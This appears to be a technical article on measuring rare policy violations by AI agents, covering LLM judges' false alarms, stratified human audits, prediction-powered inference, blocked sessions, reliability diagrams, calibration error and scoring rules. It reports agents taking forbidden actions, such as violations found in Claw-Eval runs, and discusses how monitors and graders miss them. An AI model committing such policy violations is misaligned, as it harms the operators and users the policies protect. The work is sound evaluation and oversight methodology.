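A specificity of 99.5% may be too optimistic for rules that take some judgement. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested office assistants that answer emails, and compared a language-model judge with human labels on 855 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair came from an agent with a memory of earlier work and the other from the same agent without it. In the replies without memory, the judge caught 79 of 83 violations and wrongly flagged 35 of 772 clean replies, a specificity of 95.5%. In those with memory, it caught 175 of 177 violations but wrongly flagged 112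 of 678 clean replies, a specificity of 83.5%, even though the emails were the same. At a base rate of 0.2%, only about 4% of the judge's flags would be right for replies without memory, and about 1% for replies with it. In almost half of its disagreements with the human labels, the judge had treated ordinary office routine as a violation. In another fifth, it cited information that wasn't in the reply.

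Other graders miss many violations. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to search tool calls and service logs for forbidden actions, and found 27 violations in more than 2,000 runs. This is one of the few measurements at a violation rate near 1%. A language model that read the full conversations, including every tool call, missed 12 of the 27, even though it also had the source code of the rules. When it was also given the server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. If a rule can be written as code, running the code is the obvious choice. But fixed rules find only what somebody thought to forbid, so the true number of violations may be higher than 27.

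Detection rates on planted faults can be misleading without the false-alarm rate on clean runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with four kinds of fault, even though none of these faults changed the reply and the judge couldn't have noticed them. It flagged the original clean runs just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it flagged all of those faults and none of 100 clean runs. However, zero out of 100 is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, which would mean about 360 false flags in 10,000 sessions with 20 violations.

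Human reviewers also miss defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei had two people label the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and both flagged 8 of the same conversations. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, one reviewer had missed a defect.

Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain enough information to identify a violation. In an example from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files is for HR and management only, but nothing the agent sees indicates this. A checker limited to visible content caught about 40% of such violations, so graders also need the company's records of who may see what. Wu and Gong also found that labels based on the design of the test case were wrong for 32 of 600 runs, because the agent didn't always do what the designers expected.

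Careful people also disagree about some sessions. ASSEBench, a set of recorded agent runs, has both strict and lenient human labels, and according to *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), about 10% of its items are ambiguous. If even 1% of an operator's sessions were ambiguous, they would outnumber the violations in our example by five to one, and the violation rate would depend largely on the choice between strict and lenient labels. Benchmark builders often leave such cases out. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) kept only runs that all three annotators had accepted, and the annotators were unanimous on 71% of the candidates. A grader will probably be more accurate on a set cleaned up this way than on live sessions.

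### Sessions that nobody reads

Reading every session is expensive, so many operators would send only the high-scoring ones to reviewers. In the example, suppose reviewers read the 1,000 sessions with a score of 1% or more and label them perfectly. They find 13 violations. The other seven are among the 9,000 sessions that nobody read. If the operator counts all the unread sessions as clean, the score appears to have caught every violation, and the low scores appear to overstate the risk. An operator who relies more on the score to choose sessions will read fewer low-scoring ones, and so will find fewer of the violations that the score missed.

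The remedy is a stratified audit. The operator divides the sessions into groups by score, reads a random sample from each, and records the probability $\pi_i$ with which each session could have been chosen. Each violation then counts for $1/\pi_i$ sessions:

$$\hat V = \sum_{i\ \text{read}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and $\hat V$ is the number of violations estimated by inverse-probability weighting. If reviewers read all 1,000 high-scoring sessions and a random 1 in 100 of the others (90 sessions), each violation they find among the high-scoring sessions counts as one, and each violation they find among the others counts as 100.

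That one discovery would raise the estimate from 13 to 113, when the true number is 20. The estimate is still right on average, but the sample has only about a 7% chance of including one of the seven missed violations, so most audits would give 13 and a few would give 113. An operator with 10,000 sessions can't learn much about the low-scoring ones by reading 90 of them. With a million sessions in the same proportions, the audit would read 9,000 low-scoring sessions and find about seven violations, giving an estimate of 700 missed violations. The random error would then be about 38%, which is poor but usable.

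The operator can sample more heavily where violations are more likely. For a fixed amount of reading, the most precise estimate of the total comes from sampling each group roughly in proportion to the square root of its violation rate, so sessions with a 0.2% risk should have about twice the sampling rate of those with a 0.05% risk. Most importantly, every group must have a nonzero probability of being sampled, because no weight can make up for sessions that could never be chosen. The operator also has to keep sampling after the grader seems good. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point for rankings of language models, where human sampling has to continue unless the automatic judge is perfect.

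### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

In prediction-powered inference, the grader labels every session and people label a random sample. We use the sample to estimate how far the grader's violation rate is from the human rate, then subtract that difference from the grader's rate across all sessions. If the grader flags 0.68% of all sessions, and its rate in the sample is 0.48 percentage points higher than the human rate, the estimate is 0.2%. We don't need to know the grader's sensitivity or specificity.

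*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. When violations are rare, though, this estimate can be worse than ignoring the grader. The next table shows the results of applying the paper's formulas to our grader, assuming a true violation rate of 0.2%, 10,000 human labels, and machine labels on an unlimited number of other sessions.

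| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.045 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.080 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.072 |
| Prediction-powered inference with tuning (PPI++) | 0.039 |

The plain version does badly because it has to estimate the rate of false flags, which are more common than violations. PPI++ starts with the human estimate and moves it by only a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the grader's rates on the large set and on the human sample. With the best $\lambda$ here, about 0.26, grading every session improves precision only as much as collecting about 30% more human labels would. If the grader wrongly flagged only 1 in 2,000 clean sessions instead of 1 in 200, the estimate would be as precise as one from more than three times as many human labels.

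A better use of people's time is to choose what they read. Let $\hat y_i$ be the grader's label, and combine the correction with the weights from the audit:

$$\hat V = \sum_{\text{all } i} \hat y_i + \sum_{i\ \text{read}} \frac{y_i - \hat y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose reviewers read all 68 flagged sessions and a random tenth of the rest, about 1,060 sessions altogether. They find that 18 of the flagged sessions are real violations and 50 are false flags. Only the two violations that the grader missed are still uncertain, so the typical error is about 4 violations, compared with 13 if the reviewers ignored the grader and read 1,060 sessions at random.

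The human-labeled sample has to come from the same traffic as the sessions being measured. If someone checked the grader on a benchmark where half of the sessions were violations, as in many agent-safety datasets, plain prediction-powered inference would estimate a violation rate of 5.4% instead of 0.2%. The grader has more misses than false alarms on that benchmark, so the correction raises the estimate when it should lower it. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it stays correct when the base rate changes.

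But it stays right only if the grader's error rates stay the same, and they often change. The email judge's false alarms more than tripled when the agent had a memory. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one judge mark two models' answers to the same biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, sharing the error rates between models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. An operator who replaces the agent's underlying model should therefore check the grader again.

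### Sessions that the operator stopped

If an operator blocks a session, even a perfect grader can't tell whether it would have broken the policy. Suppose the operator blocks all 200 sessions with a score of 5%. None of them contains a violation, so the score looks much too high, even though it was most useful for these sessions. If the operator counts every block as a violation, the rate is 100% and the score looks far too low. Leaving out the blocked sessions avoids both errors, but then the highest scores go untested.

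Supervision can make a risk score look too high. Suppose that reviewers watch those 200 sessions and prevent six of the eight violations. The observed rate is 1%, so a tester might conclude that 5% was five times too high. If the developer lowers the score to 1% and the operator then withdraws the reviewers, nobody will prevent violations like those six. The observed 1% was a correct estimate of the risk under supervision, but the operator needed to know the risk without it to decide whether supervision was worthwhile.

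The cleanest remedy is shadow scoring, in which the system computes and stores the score but nobody sees it or acts on it. This gives real outcomes for all scores, but it also lets violations happen that the score might have prevented. Shadow scoring usually has to end when the operator starts using the score, so later changes in the agent or its users go unmeasured. Older safeguards remain active during the test, so it measures the risk with those safeguards in place.

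After that, the operator can release a random share of the sessions that the score would normally block. Releasing 20 of the 200 gives each one a weight of ten. The expected number of violations among them is 0.8, and there's a 42% chance of seeing none, so getting a useful answer takes a long time. Releasing sessions is acceptable only where the harm is small or reversible, such as a minor refund or a draft that a person reads before it goes out. Results from small refunds may not hold for large ones. For dangerous actions, the operator could let the agent continue in a copy of the system with simulated tools, but the simulated replies may lead it to act differently than it would with the real ones.

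Some systems block single actions and log what the agent tried to do. Counting these attempts recovers some of the information lost to blocking. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only violating actions that the agent carried out, so it excludes blocked ones. That's reasonable for measuring harm, but testing a risk score on a system that blocks actions requires counting attempts too. Attempts are still an imperfect substitute for what the agent would have done without blocking, because it may respond to a block by trying something else, and ending a session at the first attempt prevents any later ones.

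The last option is to model the intervention, by estimating what would have happened in the stopped sessions from similar ones that went ahead. This requires a record of every intervention and its reason, as well as enough similar sessions. When human reviewers decide case by case, some sessions with a score of 5% will go ahead, but the reviewers may have allowed them because of something reassuring that isn't in the data. With a strict threshold, no session above it goes ahead, so the model has to extrapolate from lower scores, and there is no data to check the result against.

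### When the score and the grader share a model

If a developer uses the same language model to score sessions in advance and to grade them afterwards, or gives the scorer and the grader the same features, the two can make the same mistakes. A test will then count those mistakes as successful predictions.

In one example, 1,000 of 10,000 sessions mention passwords. The 20 violations are equally common in sessions with and without such a mention, so two are in this group and 18 are in the rest. The risk score is 5% for sessions that mention passwords and 0.2% for all others. The grader flags 90% of violations, but also 5% of the clean sessions that mention passwords.

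| Score | Sessions | Real violations | Flags | Real rate | Rate according to the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 2 | 51.7 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.2% | 9,000 | 18 | 16.2 | 0.2% | 0.18% |

The score's true AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, but measured against the grader's labels, the score looks very well calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.83. The grader has the same overall sensitivity and specificity as the one at the start, and the Rogan-Gladen correction still gives the right overall rate of 0.2%. But applying the correction to each group with the overall error rates gives 5.2% for the top group and a negative rate for the bottom one.

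Researchers have mostly tested whether a judge favours models from its own family, which is a different problem. When Ye and colleagues replaced a Claude judge and simulated user with models from other companies, Claude Opus 4.6's lead did not shrink. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* was about equally biased on its own vendor's outputs and on other vendors' outputs. These results suggest little favouritism, but a judge that treats all agents alike can still make the same mistakes as the risk score. Using another company's model as the judge may help, although two models that read the same transcript can both treat the word "password" as a sign of a violation.

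Fixed checks on what the agent did are better where they exist. For everything else, people need to label a random sample of sessions from every combination of high or low score and flag or no flag. They shouldn't see the score or the grader's verdict while labelling. The labelling form in the recommendation study displayed the judge's verdict, which, by the paper's own account, pulls human labels towards it. In the password example, people who read the 52 flagged sessions with high scores would find a violation in only about two.

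## Reliability diagrams when almost nothing happens

Once graders have labelled the sessions, we can compare the scores with the outcomes in a reliability diagram. We assume for now that all the labels are right, so any mismatch comes from the score or from chance.

The diagram for the invented score has one point for each of its four values. The horizontal axis shows the score, and the vertical axis shows the observed rate, which is the number of violations among sessions with that score divided by the number of those sessions. For the 10,000 sessions, the observed rates are 3/7,000 = 0.043%, 4/2,000 = 0.2%, 5/800 = 0.625% and 8/200 = 4%. The score and the observed rate are equal on the diagonal, so a point below it means that the score was too high. Our score has one point on the diagonal, at 0.2%, and three below it. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic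 Classifiers*, also found points below the diagonal for two sets of solar-flare forecasts, which predicted too many flares.

Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, also plot one point per score, because their scores are sums of a few small whole numbers. They switch to bins only when a score has more than 30 distinct values. A risk score for agents can have thousands of distinct values, so nearly every session would be its own point, with an observed rate of either 0% or 100%. The analyst must then combine sessions with similar scores into bins and plot each bin's average score against its observed rate.

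### Why ten equal bins fail

Sorting forecasts into ten bins of equal width goes back at least to 1920, when Hallenbeck tabulated 123 rain forecasts. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce his table, in which it rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. Ten bins worked for Hallenbeck because his forecasts covered most of the scale. Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022) note in *Calibrate* that many papers still use ten bins or fewer.

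The highest score in our example is 5%, so all 10,000 sessions fall into the first bin, which runs from 0% to 10%, and the other nine bins are empty. The diagram has a single point, at a predicted rate of 0.255% and an observed rate of 0.2%. The score looks almost perfectly calibrated, but so would any other score that stays below 10% and predicts roughly the right total number of violations. Using a hundred bins wouldn't help much, because at least 9,000 sessions would still share the first one.

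### Other bins and other axes

Equal-count bins each hold the same number of sessions. With ten bins, seven contain only sessions scored 0.05%, two contain only sessions scored 0.2%, and the last mixes sessions scored 1% and 5%. The seven lowest bins have three violations between them, so at least four have none. The last bin has 13 of the 20 violations, but it merges the two groups that an operator most needs to tell apart. Xenopoulos and colleagues warn that scores that are too high and scores that are too low can cancel out within a bin, which hides the errors.

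We can also require a minimum number of violations per bin, for example by starting at the highest score, working down, and closing a bin as soon as it has five violations. This adapts to rare events, but it biases the observed rates upward because every bin ends on a violation. With five violations per bin, the rates come out about 25% too high on average. We can avoid this bias by setting the boundaries with the predicted number of violations, which doesn't depend on the outcomes. If each bin must have at least five predicted violations, the 5% group (10 predicted) and the 1% group (8) each get their own bin, and the two lowest groups merge (7.5). The merged bin has a predicted rate of 0.083% and an observed rate of 0.078%.

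The choice of axes matters as much as the choice of bins. On logarithmic axes from 0.01% to 10%, the four scores are almost evenly spaced, and a score that is double the observed violation rate falls the same distance below the diagonal anywhere on the plot. Log-odds axes look nearly identical at these low rates and also work for scores close to 100%.

Zero has no logarithm, though, so plotting software may leave out bins without violations, which can mislead readers. Suppose the three violations in the lowest group fall into three different equal-count bins. Each of those bins has an observed rate of 0.1%, and the other four have a rate of zero. If the software leaves out those four, the diagram shows only three bins with twice the predicted rate, although the group as a whole had slightly fewer violations than predicted. Some analysts add half a violation to each empty bin. Here that gives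 0.5/1,000 = 0.05%, which happens to match the score exactly but isn't evidence that the score is accurate. It's better to merge empty bins with their neighbours, or to draw an open marker on the bottom edge with a line up to the highest plausible rate, about 0.3% for no violations in 1,000 sessions.

Smoothed curves avoid bins by estimating the violation rate at each score from nearby sessions, with closer sessions counting for more. Xenopoulos and colleagues add a learned curve to the diagram to show local patterns that bins average away. But someone still has to choose how much to smooth, just as they would have to choose a bin width, and with little smoothing a single violation creates a bump. Van Calster and colleagues' guideline for a flexible curve is 200 events, ten times as many as our example has.

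### Letting the data choose the bins

Reliability diagrams can be unstable even when the forecasts cover the whole probability scale. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows this with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Grouping these forecasts into nine, ten or eleven equal-width bins produced drastically different diagrams, and the ten-bin diagram had a sharp spike at about 25%.

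Their solution, CORP, assumes that the true rate never falls as the score rises. It finds the bins with the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm, where "violators" are neighbouring rates in the wrong order, not policy violations. For example, eight sessions can be listed from lowest to highest score, with 1 for a policy violation and 0 for none. Each session starts as its own bin. Whenever a bin has a higher rate than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and gives them their joint rate.

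| Step | Rates, from lowest to highest score |
|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Merge sessions 3 and 4 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Add session 5, because 1/2 is higher than 0 | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 0, 1 |
| Merge sessions 6 and 7 | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1 |

The rates now never fall, so the algorithm stops. Each flat stretch is a bin, and its height is the observed rate in that bin. The outcomes alone determine where the bins begin and end, so two analysts with the same data will draw the same diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that no other set of non-falling rates fits the outcomes better under any proper scoring rule, the family of penalties that includes the Brier score and log loss. Our score has four values, and sessions with the same score start in the same bin. The four observed rates already rise, so CORP does not change them.

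CORP has more trouble when every session has a different score and violations are rare. Every step above zero needs at least one violation, so 20 violations can produce at most 21 steps, and usually far fewer. The curve is exactly 0% for every session that scores below the lowest-scoring violation. Long flat steps follow, which may mean that there are too few violations to reveal a rise or that the score fails to rank the sessions. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, point out that flat segments also appear where the true rate falls as the score rises. With 20 violations, it will often be impossible to tell which explanation is right.

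The top end of the curve is the least stable part and matters most to an operator who blocks high-scoring sessions. The curve's last value is the highest violation rate in any run of sessions that ends at the top score. If each of the top sessions has a true risk of 5%, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten highest-scoring sessions contains a violation, which makes the curve end at 10% or more. If the highest-scoring session contains a violation, the curve ends at 100%.

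Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, address this by adding a minimum and maximum bin size to the PAV algorithm. In their experiments, each bin held between 5% and 20% of the data. The minimum would be 500 sessions in our example, so the 200 sessions that score 5% would have to share a bin with 300 that score 1%. Requiring a minimum number of predicted violations per bin would probably suit rare events better.

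### What a calibrated score would look like

Even a perfectly calibrated score will miss the diagonal by chance. Consistency bands show by how much. To simulate them, we assume that the score is right and take these steps:

1. For each session, draw a simulated outcome that is a violation with a probability equal to the session's score.
2. Run the PAV algorithm on the simulated outcomes.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more.
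4. At each score, mark the range that contains the middle 90% of the simulated rates.

The bands for our example are roughly as follows.

| Score | Observed rate | 90% consistency band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.043% | 0.014% to 0.1% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.05% to 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.625% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 5% | 4% | 2.5% to 7.5% |

All four observed rates are inside their bands, so the data are compatible with a calibrated score, but also with many miscalibrated ones. If the true rate among the sessions that score 5% were only 3%, the point would still fall inside its band about 72% of the time. Each band applies to one score value at a time, so even a perfectly calibrated score would have at least one of its four points outside its band in about one test in five. One point outside therefore isn't strong evidence against the score.

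The published method needs care when events are rare. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested the bands on simulated forecasts that covered the whole probability scale, and even the lowest of their three distributions had an average forecast of about 19%. When a test has more than 5,000 cases, their software by default computes the consistency bands with large-sample formulas instead of resampling. Ten thousand sessions with 20 violations exceed that threshold but contain too few violations for the formulas to be reliable, so an analyst should switch back to resampling. The method also assumes that sessions are independent, so the bands will usually be too narrow if many sessions are runs of the same task.

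Dimitriadis and colleagues also offer confidence bands, which surround the estimated curve instead of the diagonal. Their software simulates these bands from the PAV rates. Where the curve is at 0%, at the bottom of the scale, no simulated session contains a violation, so the band has no width. The diagram would then show no uncertainty about the violation rate for thousands of low-scoring sessions, just because none of them happened to contain a violation.

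### The ratio, the intercept and the slope

The simplest summary is the observed number of violations divided by the expected number, which is the sum of all the scores. In the example, this ratio is 20/25.5 = 0.78, so the score predicted too many violations. This could easily be chance, because even with a perfectly calibrated score, about one test in six would have 20 or fewer violations.

The ratio doesn't depend on bins, but it doesn't show which sessions had the violations. For that we can use the logistic regression from the first section, which has a slope of 0.96 with a standard error of about 0.13. The slope measures how well the score's relative risks match the real ones. A score of 5% implies odds of a violation about 105 times those implied by a score of 0.05%. If the slope were 1, the real odds would differ by the same factor. If it were 0.5, they would differ only by the square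 root of 105, or about 10, and the score would greatly exaggerate the difference between safe and risky sessions.

A slope below 1 often means the developer fitted the score too closely to a small training set, but bad labels can also cause it. If we replace the true labels with those of the grader from the previous section, who wrongly flags 0.5% of clean sessions, the slope falls from 0.96 to about 0.37. An analyst who sees a slope that low should check the labels before changing the score.

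The useful intercept is the −0.25 from the first section, which comes from a separate fit with the slope fixed at 1. It means that the predicted odds are about 28% too high overall. The regression that gave the slope of 0.96 also gives an intercept of −0.42, but this has little meaning on its own. It is the correction at a score of 50% (a log-odds of zero), far above any score in the data.

Neither fit works for every score. A score of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds, and a slope can't be estimated for a score that takes only one value.

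### Expected calibration error

Papers on AI usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the predicted and observed rates, weighted by bin size. Let $N$ be the number of sessions, and let $O_b$ and $E_b$ be the observed and predicted numbers of violations in bin $b$. The ECE is then

$$ECE = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b |O_b - E_b|$$

For our four groups, the gaps are 0.5, 0, 3 and 2 violations, so the ECE is 5.5/10,000 = 0.00055. This is very small, but some worse scores also have a small ECE on the same sessions.

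| Score | ECE, one bin per value | ECE, ten equal-width bins | Observed/expected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four-value score | 0.00055 | 0.00055 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| The same score times ten | 0.0235 | 0.0235 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 0.2% for every session | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0% for every session | 0.002 | 0.002 | undefined | 0.5 |
| 5% for 400 clean sessions, 0% for the rest | 0.004 | 0 | 1 | 0.48 |

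The constant score has a perfect ECE of zero, but it is useless for choosing sessions. "Never" has an ECE of only 0.002, although it misses every violation. Princeton's tracker subtracts the calibration error from one, so "Never" would score 0.998 on that scale. The last score in the table is wrong about every session it singles out, but its ECE with ten equal-width bins is also zero, because all the sessions fall in one bin and the predicted and actual totals match.

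This is bound to happen when violations are rare. The ECE can never exceed the average prediction plus the base rate, so in our example any score that predicts 0.2% on average has an ECE of at most 0.004, however badly it distributes those predictions. A low ECE shows little more than that the score doesn't predict far too many violations overall.

A score that is the same for every case can be well calibrated even though it can't tell cases apart. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts "cat" with 70% confidence for each of ten pictures, seven of which show cats. Such scores can also arise by accident. Ustun and Rudin tested ways of turning a statistical model into a simple points system, including on data from 41,188 telemarketing calls. One method rounded every weight to zero and so gave everyone the same risk, 11.9%, when 11.3% had opened an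 account. Its calibration error on the training data was 0.6%, the lowest of all the methods, and only its AUROC of 0.5 showed that it couldn't rank customers by risk. For this reason, Ustun and Rudin selected their models by AUROC.

Matsubara and colleagues measured how the ECE shrinks as the base rate falls. They trained and tested one model on simulated data with 50% positives, so it was well calibrated, and its ECE was 0.0138. They trained a second model on data with 1% positives and tested it on data with none. Its ECE was 0.0094, which looks better, although none of the positives it predicted occurred.

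Researchers still use the ECE for agents. *NEXUS* (2026) scores the risk of an agent's plan from nine features, such as its length and whether any of its steps are irreversible. Recalibration cut the scorer's ECE by a factor of about 6.5, and the paper presents this as assurance that its thresholds are on a scale that reflects real unsafe rates. But the test set was 15% of 428 synthetic cases, or about 64. If they were split evenly into ten bins and half were unsafe, even a perfectly calibrated score would get an ECE of around 0.16 by chance. Sixty-four cases are also too few to check whether a score of 0.1% is right. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a useful score needs resolution (another word for discrimination) as well as calibration.

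### Correcting the calibration error

The choice of bins can bias the ECE in either direction. Wide bins let errors cancel, which makes the ECE too low. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) uses the ECE despite this bias because it only compares ECE values, but when violations are rare, the cancellation can reverse even a comparison. In the table above, the misdirected score has a lower ECE than the useful one if we use ten equal-width bins.

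Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because chance differences between predicted and observed rates count as errors. Splitting our sessions into ten equal-count bins raises the ECE from 0.00055 to at least 0.00085, although the scores and outcomes stay the same. With one session per bin, it would be about 0.0045. Even with four bins, a perfectly calibrated score would have an average ECE of 0.00077, which is higher than our score's 0.00055.

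A debiased estimate tries to subtract the part that is due to chance. This is easiest with squared gaps. For a bin with $n$ sessions, a predicted rate $s$, a true rate $p$ and an observed rate $\hat p$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,(\hat p - s)^2 = (p-s)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The last term is noise, and we can estimate it from the observed rate. In the example, the average squared gap, weighted by sessions, is 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, and the estimated noise is 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. Subtracting the noise gives a debiased error of −1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Since the true error can't be negative, we can conclude only that the gaps are no larger than chance would produce.

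Dividing the total gap by the number of violations fixes the problem of scale. Our score gets 5.5/20, or 27.5%, and "never" gets 100%, which are easier to interpret than 0.00055 and 0.002. But the constant score still gets 0%, and a perfectly calibrated score would get about 30% by chance alone.

Other versions of the ECE change the weights. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) criticises the ECE for being dominated by the majority class and describes, among other remedies, calculating it only for the highest predictions. For the top 2% of our sessions it is 0.01, because the score was 5% and the observed rate was 4%. This version suits an operator who acts only on those sessions. *Explain then Rank* (2024) uses a class-balanced ECE for search results, after finding that the ordinary ECE favoured a model whose scores were bunched at the low end. With violations, any extra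 weight should go to the gaps between predicted and observed rates, never to the outcomes. If the 20 violations counted as much as all 9,980 clean sessions together, the weighted "observed rate" for a score of 5% would be about 95%.

Matsubara and colleagues replace the gap with a statistical test. Their test-based calibration error (TCE) is the percentage of predictions that differ significantly from the observed rate in their bin. The TCE was 95.5% for the model that predicted 1% when nothing happened. On a real dataset with few positives, two models had nearly the same ECE, 0.0044 and 0.0043, but TCEs of 40% and 60%, so neither was well calibrated.

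The TCE can miss errors when there are few violations, because a test with too little data rarely finds a significant difference. With one bin per value and a 5% significance level, our four-value score and the constant score both get 0%. If we double all four values, the TCE is only 10%. The test detects the error in the two highest groups, which have 1,000 sessions in total, but misses it in the other 9,000 sessions, where 15 predicted violations and 7 observed ones aren't enough to reject either group's score.

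## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

A constant score can have a calibration error of zero even though it can't tell sessions apart, and the AUROC stays the same when every score is ten times too high. A proper scoring rule reflects both faults in a single number. It gives each session a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome, and the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast is the true probability. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty.

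### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Write $q$ for the forecast, with $y = 1$ for a session with a violation and $y = 0$ for a clean one. The Brier score and the logarithmic score (log score) are

$$BS = (q-y)^2, \qquad LS = -y \ln q - (1-y)\ln(1-q)$$

and lower is better for both. A forecast of 5% costs 0.0025 (Brier) or 0.051 (log) if the session is clean, and 0.90 or 3.0 if it contains a violation.

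Suppose the true probability is $p$. The expected Brier penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is zero only when $q = p$, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected log penalty is $-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$. Its slope in $q$ is $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$, which is negative below $p$ and positive above it, so the expected penalty is again lowest at $q = p$.

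Some natural-looking penalties fail this test. The absolute error $|q-y|$ has an expected value of $p + q(1-2p)$, which is lowest at $q = 0$ whenever $p$ is below 50%. On our 10,000 sessions, the average absolute error is 0.0045 for the four-value score and 0.002 for "never". *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) examines a less obvious case, a gambling score that seismologists had used to rank earthquake forecasts. Forecasters bet their probabilities against one another. The paper proves that a wrong forecast can score better on average than the true probability, and that the direction of the bias depends on which other forecasts take part.

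### Why the two scores disagree about rare events

A skill score compares a forecast's average penalty with that of a reference forecast:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\bar S}{\bar S_{\text{ref}}}$$

In the next table the reference is a constant forecast of 0.2%, the base rate.

| Forecast | Brier score | Brier skill | Log score | Log skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four-value score | 0.001967 | 1.4% | 0.01200 | 16.8% |
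| 0.2% for every session | 0.001996 | 0 | 0.01443 | 0 |
| "Never" (0%) | 0.002 | −0.2% | infinite | undefined |
| The four-value score times ten | 0.006979 | −250% | 0.03408 | −136% |
| The four-value score divided by ten | 0.001991 | 0.2% | 0.01432 | 0.7% |

Brier skill and log skill are usually closer for common events than for rare ones. In the solar-flare data that Dimitriadis and colleagues use, a flare occurred on about 30% of days, and the best forecast had a Brier skill of 32% and a log skill of 27%.

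The Brier skill is so low in our example because each violation adds a squared error of almost 1 unless the forecast was high. The error is 0.999 after a forecast of 0.05%, and still 0.90 after a forecast of 5%. For a calibrated score, the Brier skill equals the average forecast for violating sessions minus the average for clean ones. If we replace our four values with the observed rates, these averages are 1.8% and 0.2%, which gives a skill of 1.6%. The score is still useful, because the 1,000 sessions with the highest scores contain 13 of the 20 violations. A Brier skill close to zero is therefore not enough reason to reject a score for rare violations.

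The Brier score depends on the difference between the forecast and the true probability, while the log score depends mostly on their ratio. If the true probability $p$ is small, a forecast ten times too high adds $81p^2$ to the expected Brier penalty, and one ten times too low adds only $0.81p^2$. The same errors add about $6.7p$ and $1.4p$ to the expected log penalty. Both rules penalize the overestimate more, by a factor of 100 for the Brier score and about 5 for the log score.

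In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson objects that if an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400. Serafini and colleagues give the general rule that when the true probability is below 50%, zero beats every forecast above twice that probability. On our sessions, a constant forecast of 0.5% gets a Brier score of 0.002005, which is worse than the 0.002 for a constant forecast of zero, even though zero means a violation is impossible and 20 occurred.

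The true probability still gets the best expected Brier score, so Jewson goes too far in concluding that meteorologists should stop using it. The example only concerns the order of two wrong forecasts. For an operator who would step in only at a risk of 30%, a forecast of "never" and one of 0.5% are equally good. But most operators dealing with rare violations would want to act at much lower probabilities, and for them the log score is the better default.

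### Forecasts of exactly zero

The log penalty for a violation is $-\ln q$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. A single violation in a session with a forecast of exactly 0% makes the average penalty infinite, however good the other forecasts were. A Korean solar-flare forecast in the data of Dimitriadis and colleagues had an infinite log score for this reason, although it was one of the better calibrated of four forecasts and had a better Brier score than a forecast from Dublin.

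Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who found it unacceptable to treat a forecast of zero for something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin". His objection has some force when the zero comes only from rounding. But a risk score of 0% means that a violation is impossible, and an operator may stop auditing sessions that receive it.

The usual fix is to set a floor and raise any lower forecast to it. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which studies human forecasters, notes that log scoring would require adjusting their forecasts of 0 and 1, which were not uncommon, and uses the Brier score instead.

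The choice of floor can determine the result. Suppose our score gave 0% instead of 0.05% to the 7,000 sessions in the lowest group, three of which contain a violation.

| Floor | Total log penalty for the 7,000 sessions | Log skill over all 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 62.2 | −8% |
| One in a million | 41.5 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 28.3 | 15% |
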